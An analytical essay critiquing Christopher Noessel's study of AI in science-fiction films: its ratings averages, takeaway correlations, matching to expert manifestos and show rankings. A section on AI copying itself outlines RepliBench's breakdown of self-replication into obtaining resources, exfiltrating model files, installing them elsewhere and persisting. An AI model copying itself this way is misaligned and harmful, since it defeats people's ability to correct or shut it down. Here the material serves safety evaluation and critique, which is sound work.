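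He showed his working for spontaneous sentience. Of its twelve shows, *Hide and Seek* and *Enthiran* had no rating. The other ten were:

| Film | Tomatometer |
|---|---|
| *Avengers: Age of Ultron* | 75% |
| *Short Circuit* | 57% |
| *Tron: Legacy* | 51% |
| *Short Circuit 2* | 48% |
| *Electric Dreams* | 47% |
| *Star Trek: The Motion Picture* | 44% |
| *Bicentennial Man* | 36% |
| *Terminator Salvation* | 33% |
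| *Superman III* | 26% |
| *Stealth* | 13% |

The ratings add up to 430, so their mean is 43%. Noessel gives 42%, a trivial difference, and he may have used slightly different ratings. The choice of films affects the mean more. *Terminator Salvation* is the only *Terminator* film among the twelve, even though a character in *Terminator 2* explains that Skynet became self-aware soon after the military switched it on. Critics liked *Terminator 2* far better, and adding one film with a rating of 90% would raise the mean from 43% to 47%.

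Noessel told film-makers that if they were working with a premise near the bottom of the list, the odds of success were against them. He also said that a premise's place on the list did not necessarily show how smart it was. The best-rated takeaway, at 96%, is that AI will not be able to fool us. It is also the rarest, appearing in at most two shows, so its rating reflects how much critics liked one or two titles and is almost no evidence about the premise itself.

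The averages range from 21% to 96% across the list, but only from 58% to 74% for the seven most common takeaways. Averages of a few films vary more than averages of many, so rare takeaways will tend to appear at both ends of a ranking like this. Noessel gave a similar warning about his ranking of countries but didn't repeat it for film-makers.

*Black Mirror* makes the top of the list even less reliable. Noessel had one high rating for the whole series and gave it to every episode. He linked the takeaway about mind crimes closely to *Black Mirror*, so its 95% average probably includes that one rating several times.

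His advice has the most support for spontaneous sentience, where only one of the ten rated films scored above 57%. Even there, the premise may not explain the low scores. *Stealth* might have had bad reviews with any other explanation for its rebellious aircraft. A film can also succeed despite poor reviews, as *Transformers: Age of Extinction*, also in the survey, did by taking more than a billion dollars at the box office.

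### Which takeaways occur together

Noessel also wanted to know which takeaways tend to appear in the same stories, so he calculated a Pearson correlation for every pair. On Sci-fi interfaces, he admitted that he was at the limit of his statistical skills and that his sample was small. A Pearson correlation measures how closely two things vary together. *Understanding Correlation*, an online lesson, explains that it runs from +1 for a perfect positive relationship to −1 for a perfect negative one, and that 0 means no relationship.

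For tags, which a show either has or lacks, the formula needs only four numbers. Let N be the number of shows, a the number with one takeaway, b the number with the other and c the number with both:

r = (N × c − a × b) / √(a × (N − a) × b × (N − b))

By chance, about a × b / N shows would have both takeaways. The correlation is positive if more shows than that have both, and negative if fewer do.

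Noessel's strongest pair, at 57%, joined "We will use AI to replace people we have lost" with "AI will not be able to fool us". He thought this made sense, because a perfect copy of a dead person would leave a story without tension. But the second takeaway is the one in last place. Suppose that one show of 120 carries it, three carry the other, and they have one show in common:

r = (120 × 1 − 1 × 3) / √(1 × 119 × 3 × 117) ≈ 0.57

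The score is the same if one takeaway has two shows and the other has six, with two in common. Either way, one or two stories are enough to produce the highest correlation in the study. Among hundreds of pairs, a few coincidences of this size are likely.

The coefficient is not a proportion of shows, although Noessel described it as showing how often things appear together, and writing it as a percentage makes it look like one. In the example with one show and three, every show with the rarer takeaway also has the more common one, but only a third of the shows with the more common takeaway have both.

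Two pairs of takeaways tied for second place at 56%. One paired the loss of privacy with mind crimes, and Noessel suspected that *Black Mirror* accounted for almost all of it. The other paired the loss of privacy with AIs that keep each other in balance, which he attributed to *Colossus* and *Person of Interest*. The score supports this, since takeaways found in three and four shows, with two shows in common, would score 0.56. He also reasoned that several AIs matter only if they are super AIs, and that privacy is nearly impossible once a super AI exists, but two shows are too few to test this.

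Noessel said there were 630 combinations. Thirty-five takeaways make 595 different pairs (35 × 34 / 2), and adding the 35 pairings of a takeaway with itself makes 630. Those 35 always correlate perfectly and form the black diagonal in his chart. A list of 36 takeaways would also give 630 different pairs, but he did not add the 36th, about governance, until July.

At the other end, one pair scored 0: "Who controls the drones has the power" and "AI will seek to subjugate us". Noessel concluded that this was the only pair that had never occurred together. But a Pearson correlation of 0 means that two takeaways appear together as often as chance predicts. In an invented set of 120 shows, this would happen if one takeaway appeared in 12 shows, the other in 10, and both in one. If two takeaways never appear together, the correlation is negative. With invented totals of 12 and 6 shows out of 120,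 it would be about −0.08. If his 0 is a true Pearson score, at least one show in his spreadsheet has both tags.

The three pairs that tied for next lowest suggest what went wrong. Noessel could name one film for each:

- *Alphaville*, where AI solves problems and also seeks to eliminate humans
- *Prometheus*, where it does what people cannot and they become immaterial to it
- *Her*, where it evolves quickly and people become immaterial to it

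The four takeaways in these pairs rank 8th, 9th, 14th and 15th, so they probably have around eleven or twelve shows each. Two takeaways with eleven shows each would be expected to have one show in common by chance. These pairs therefore seem to have scores very close to zero, and Noessel probably sorted all the pairs by their distance from zero, ignoring minus signs. Pairs that occur together less often than chance would predict would have negative scores, which he never mentions.

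Most of the scores were low, which Noessel took as good news for writers because it left many new combinations to try. He added that an unused combination is not necessarily a story worth telling. But a low score doesn't reliably show that a combination is unused. If one show has a rare takeaway and 20 have a common one, the correlation between the two cannot exceed about 0.2, even if the show with the rare takeaway also has the common one.

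Noessel was right that writers had many combinations of takeaways left to try, and his own tags show far more untried pairs than the one he reported. For example, two shows have the takeaway "AI will be too human." Even if each had nine takeaways, as many as the issues Noessel later named for *Person of Interest*, the two shows could pair it with at most 16 of the other 34. At least 18 pairs involving this takeaway would therefore never have occurred.

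## How the takeaways were grouped and matched to experts' demands

Noessel's counts and correlations compared the takeaways only with one another. On 29 May 2018 he began the comparison the study was meant for, sorting the takeaways by whether experts were asking for anything related to them. He called takeaways for which he found no such demand "pure fiction".

### From nine manifestos to one list

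No single institution speaks for AI research, so Noessel collected documents in which experts say what should be done about AI. He called them manifestos, and Sci-fi interfaces lists nine. Three come from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. Two are books, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Stuart Armstrong's *Smarter Than Us*. The other four are the mission statement of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the tenets of the Partnership on AI, a report on malicious uses of AI, and a panel study from AAAI, a researchers' association. The selection leans towards people who worry about very powerful future AI, and it includes nothing from regulators or trade unions.

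Noessel searched the manifestos for "imperatives", or demands such as "AI must be free from bias". He tagged each one with its source and checked the other manifestos for something similar. His list has 48 imperatives on a recount that includes sub-items. He called this step "lossy compression", a term for shrinking a file by discarding some detail, and said it rested on his own interpretation. Any demand missing from the list could not be matched to a film.

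### The matching

Noessel then worked through the takeaways:

1. He dismissed those that the Future of Life Institute lists as myths.
2. He gave two takeaways a "pass". He thought the manifestos' overall goals already covered "AI will be useful servants", and he took "AI will be replicable, amplifying any of its problems" as a given.
3. He tagged each remaining takeaway with every imperative he thought was related to it.
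4. He set up his spreadsheet to highlight any takeaway or imperative without a partner.

Noessel's example on Sci-fi interfaces is "AI will seek to subjugate us", which he matched to two imperatives. One is that AI must be valid, meaning it must not do what we don't want it to do. A computer that enslaves its makers fails that test. The other is that the goals of general AI must be aligned with ours, and a machine that wants to rule people has a goal they do not share. The films show a disaster and the manifestos call for ways to prevent it, so a match means only that they share a subject. *Colossus*, for example, can count towards validity even if it doesn't show how engineers might achieve it.

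Noessel alone judged all 1,680 possible links between the 35 takeaways and the 48 demands. Some of his decisions are hard to explain. Sci-fi interfaces lists "We must research and build ASIs that balance each other" (ASIs are super AIs) among the demands that no show illustrates, although "Multiple AIs balance" is one of his takeaways. It also lists as missing the demand that AI be secure against malefactors. Yet "Evil will use AI for evil" is the second most common takeaway, and Noessel described the crime-prevention system in *Psycho-Pass: The Movie* as hacked.

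In June 2018 Noessel reported that 22 imperatives matched a takeaway and 27 did not. His July poster raised the unmatched total to 29. The June lists contain only 25 unmatched imperatives, or 26 if the general heading "We must create effective public policy" is counted.

Noessel described the myths as things that "just aren't true", but the Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* makes a narrower point about consciousness. It treats whether a machine has experiences as an interesting question but one that is irrelevant to the danger, because an AI's actions will affect people whether or not it is conscious. Likewise, it argues that the real worry is a very competent machine with the wrong goals, which needs no malice to do harm. A film about a conscious AI could therefore be irrelevant to the risk without being wrong about consciousness.

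### The pure fiction takeaways

In his post on pure fiction, Noessel said that 12 takeaways matched none of the experts' demands, but he named only 11. He grouped them by his guesses about why experts had not mentioned them, and invited the manifestos' authors to correct him.

| Noessel's reason | Takeaways |
|---|---|
| General AI is still a long way off | AI will be regular citizens; AI will be "special" citizens |
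| AI will mostly be what we program it to be | AI will be evil; AI will spontaneously emerge sentience or emotions; AI will want to become human; neuroreplication (copying human minds) will have unintended effects; AI will be too human; AI will learn to value life |
| Some stories are really about us | AI will not be able to fool us; humans will willingly replicate themselves as AI |
| Some things go without saying | AI will be replicable, amplifying any problems |

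This list includes evil AI, although Noessel had supposedly removed the myths beforehand, and replicable AI, which he had exempted. Three of the survey's ten most common takeaways are on it: "special" citizens, evil AI and spontaneous sentience.

Noessel's comments show that these takeaways have little in common. He disliked "AI will learn to value life" most, because it implies that people are so lovable that a hostile machine will stop being hostile on its own. He expected that programmers would have to build in good goals from the start. He rejected "AI will not be able to fool us", which concerns a subject experts care about, because people are fooled all the time. But he called the questions about AI citizens good and even important. Yet on Sci-fi interfaces he gave the same advice about all of these takeaways, which was to stop telling such stories or to teach audiences to see them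 for what they are.

### Does an AI have moral or legal status?

Noessel set the citizen takeaways aside because, he wrote, the consensus was that general AI was a long way off. The page he used for the myths concludes instead that "we simply don't know", citing a poll at a 2015 conference where the researchers' median estimate for human-level AI was 2045 and some guessed it would take hundreds of years.

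The subject also appears in one of Noessel's nine source manifestos, the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which lists what "legal and ethical status" AI should have among the questions that deserve research funding. That question does not appear among the imperatives he condensed from the manifestos. They do include a related demand, "We must avoid mind crimes", which makes sense only if people could wrong an artificial mind.

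Researchers have since taken up the question, even though there is no agreement that general AI exists. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) summarises the debate. On one side, Long, Sebo and others argued in 2024 that some AI systems had a realistic chance of being conscious or robustly agentic in the near future, and that companies should prepare. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in 2025 that, on the major theories of wellbeing, some existing systems may have wellbeing even if they are not conscious. On the other side, Anil Seth accepts that overlooking a conscious AI would be dangerous but focuses on the risk of seeing consciousness where there is none. *Artificial Persons* (2026) makes an argument about AI's standing that does not depend on whether AI can be sentient.

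Companies have acted on the possibility too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic included a welfare assessment in the documentation for its Opus 4 model and let some of its models end persistently abusive conversations, as an easy precaution in case the models' welfare matters. But experts do not all agree. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered the judgements of 272 experts, quotes one comment that current systems are "very probably welfare-irrelevant" and another that neglecting their welfare could normalise a moral catastrophe.

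Noessel's method needs only a demand, and *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* now explicitly demands that AI systems not receive legal personhood and that nobody design them so that they deserve it. The Future of Life Institute publicised the declaration as a set of 33 principles. *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the coalition behind the declaration includes labour unions, faith groups and AI researchers. It also mentions that the historian Yuval Harari called at Davos for a global ban on AI personhood.

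If Noessel added the declaration to his manifestos, both citizen takeaways would have a match, because the films show AI citizens and the declaration seeks to prevent them. The takeaway "AI will seek to subjugate us" matched the demand for validity in the same way. The 2018 sorting of the two citizen takeaways no longer holds, and it may have been doubtful from the start, given the Asilomar question.

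### Can an AI copy itself?

Noessel set aside AI that copies itself for a different reason. He granted that an escaped AI would be hard to "kill" partly because it could make copies, but he considered this a secondary concern, since copies of a beneficial AI would do no harm. This reasoning doesn't address harmful AI, which copying makes hard to stop. One of his own imperatives is that people must be able to correct or unplug an AI, and unplugging one machine achieves little if the program is also running on another.

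Noessel's sources also covered this subject. The second-to-last Asilomar principle calls for strict safety and control measures on systems designed to improve or replicate themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number. Noessel could have matched the takeaway to that principle in 2018.

Evaluators have since begun testing AI models directly for the ability to copy themselves. In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests that divides the task into obtaining resources, getting a model's files out of a secured system, installing them elsewhere and keeping the copy running. The best of the five models it tested could do many of the individual steps, though the institute did not yet consider any of the models a credible threat. An institute would not build such tests for a concern it thought too obvious to mention, so this takeaway also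 belongs among the matched ones.

### The ten best shows

Noessel also used the matches to rank the shows. He announced the ten best in a script for an imaginary awards ceremony, the Fritzes, named after Fritz Lang, the director of *Metropolis*. A show earned one point for each takeaway that matched an imperative and lost five for each "pointless and distracting myth". He then multiplied the sum by the show's Tomatometer rating to reward films that were good as well as accurate.

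The multiplication works as intended only when the sum is positive. These four shows are invented:

| Show | Matches | Myths | Sum | Tomatometer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 | 90% | 5.4 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 6 | 40% | 2.4 |
| C | 3 | 1 | −2 | 90% | −1.8 |
| D | 3 | 1 | −2 | 40% | −0.8 |

A correctly ranks above B. C and D carry the same lessons, and critics liked C much more, but C ranks below D because its larger multiplier makes its negative score lower. A show with one myth needs six matches to score above zero, so negative scores may be common in the full ranking. They would not have affected the top ten if at least ten shows scored above zero.

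*Person of Interest* scored highest, followed by *Alien* and *Colossus*. Noessel pointed out that a series has many chances to make a mistake and that this one avoided them all. But its five seasons also gave it many chances to collect points, and the formula doesn't adjust for length. He said its lead was "beyond a margin of error", but he did not estimate that margin.

*The Terminator* ranked eighth, which is surprising because Noessel had named the *Terminator* series as the exception that keeps the story of inherently evil AI going. If he tagged the first film with that myth, it must have had at least six matches to finish with a positive score. More likely, he blamed the series as a whole and didn't tag this film with the myth.

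### The poster

On 10 July 2018 Noessel published a poster that combines the whole study in one diagram. Lines run from the shows to their takeaways, from the takeaways to the related imperatives, and from the imperatives to the manifestos. The size of the type shows how often each takeaway appears in the survey. Noessel also regrouped the takeaways by severity, using colour and order, so that the lines from a film show at a glance whether its lessons are mostly hopeful or mostly grim. He does not explain in his tour of the poster how he judged severity.

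He had also added two manifestos. One was Google's AI principles, published the month before. The other was Big Medium's *The Juvet Agenda* (2017), which came out of the Norwegian retreat. Noessel had co-written the agenda and had left it out in May to keep the analysis more objective. Including it led him to add a related imperative as well as the takeaway about governance. He reported with some pleasure that the agenda was the most connected manifesto.

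That result is weak evidence that the agenda anticipated the concerns of science fiction. Noessel helped write the agenda at the same retreat where he and others were sorting films by theme, and he later decided which imperatives it contained. The agenda is also very broad. *AI and the Juvet Agenda* (Follett, 2017) lists its main areas as power and control, bias and transparency, well-being, and perspectives for action. The 20 participants said they had arrived at more questions than answers, so Noessel had to turn questions into demands before he could match them.

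### A grouping made with software

In *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025) grouped films by a method that relies less on one person's judgement. They found 113 films through keyword searches on IMDb, collected 565 pages of synopses from the site, and ran them through Alceste, a text-analysis program. Alceste reduces words to their basic forms, cuts the text into short passages, and divides the passages into classes with distinctive vocabularies. It sorted 73% of the text into six classes, which the researchers then named.

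| Class | Share of classified text | Typical words | Typical films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 22% | ship, rebel, imperial, falcon | *Star Wars* |
| Antagonist | 27% | grab, fire, door, gun | *Terminator*, *RoboCop* |
| Relationship | 17% | human, artificial, creation, scientist | *Blade Runner*, *Morgan* |
| Production | 14% | tell, must, need, enigma | *Interstellar*, *The Imitation Game* |
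| Rule | 12% | says, matrix, answer, phone | *The Matrix* and its sequels |
| Institution | 8% | computer, soviet, president, military | *Colossus*, *WarGames* |

A further statistical step arranged the classes along two axes. Peiro and colleagues interpreted one as running from individual machines to whole systems, and the other from good to bad prospects for humanity. Together, the axes gave four representations of AI: an individual that supports humanity, an individual that opposes it, a system that works for it and a system that works against it.

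Running the same synopses through the same program with the same settings should produce the same six classes, whereas a second person tagging Noessel's shows would certainly have differed from him somewhere. But only the word lists are repeatable, not the researchers' interpretation of them. The words "ship", "rebel" and "falcon" don't indicate that AI supports humanity. The researchers drew that meaning from their knowledge of *Star Wars*, which accounts for ten of their 113 films, an even larger presence than in Noessel's survey.

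The wording of a synopsis can be a poor guide to how a film treats AI, as *Terminator 2* shows. Peiro and colleagues print a passage from its synopsis as an example of the "antagonist" class, in which the Terminator pushes the boy John to safety and shoots at the machine hunting him. Alceste grouped the passage with other gunfights because it is full of guns and doors, though a viewer would almost certainly notice that one of the two machines is protecting a human being.

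Synopses also describe events better than implications. A program could extract what the car does from a summary of "The Ricks Must Be Crazy", but the summary might not state the lesson Noessel drew. Longer synopses also supply more passages, so a film's influence on the classes depends partly on the length of its synopsis. Because Peiro and colleagues compared films only with other films, their method could not have found a story missing from all of them.
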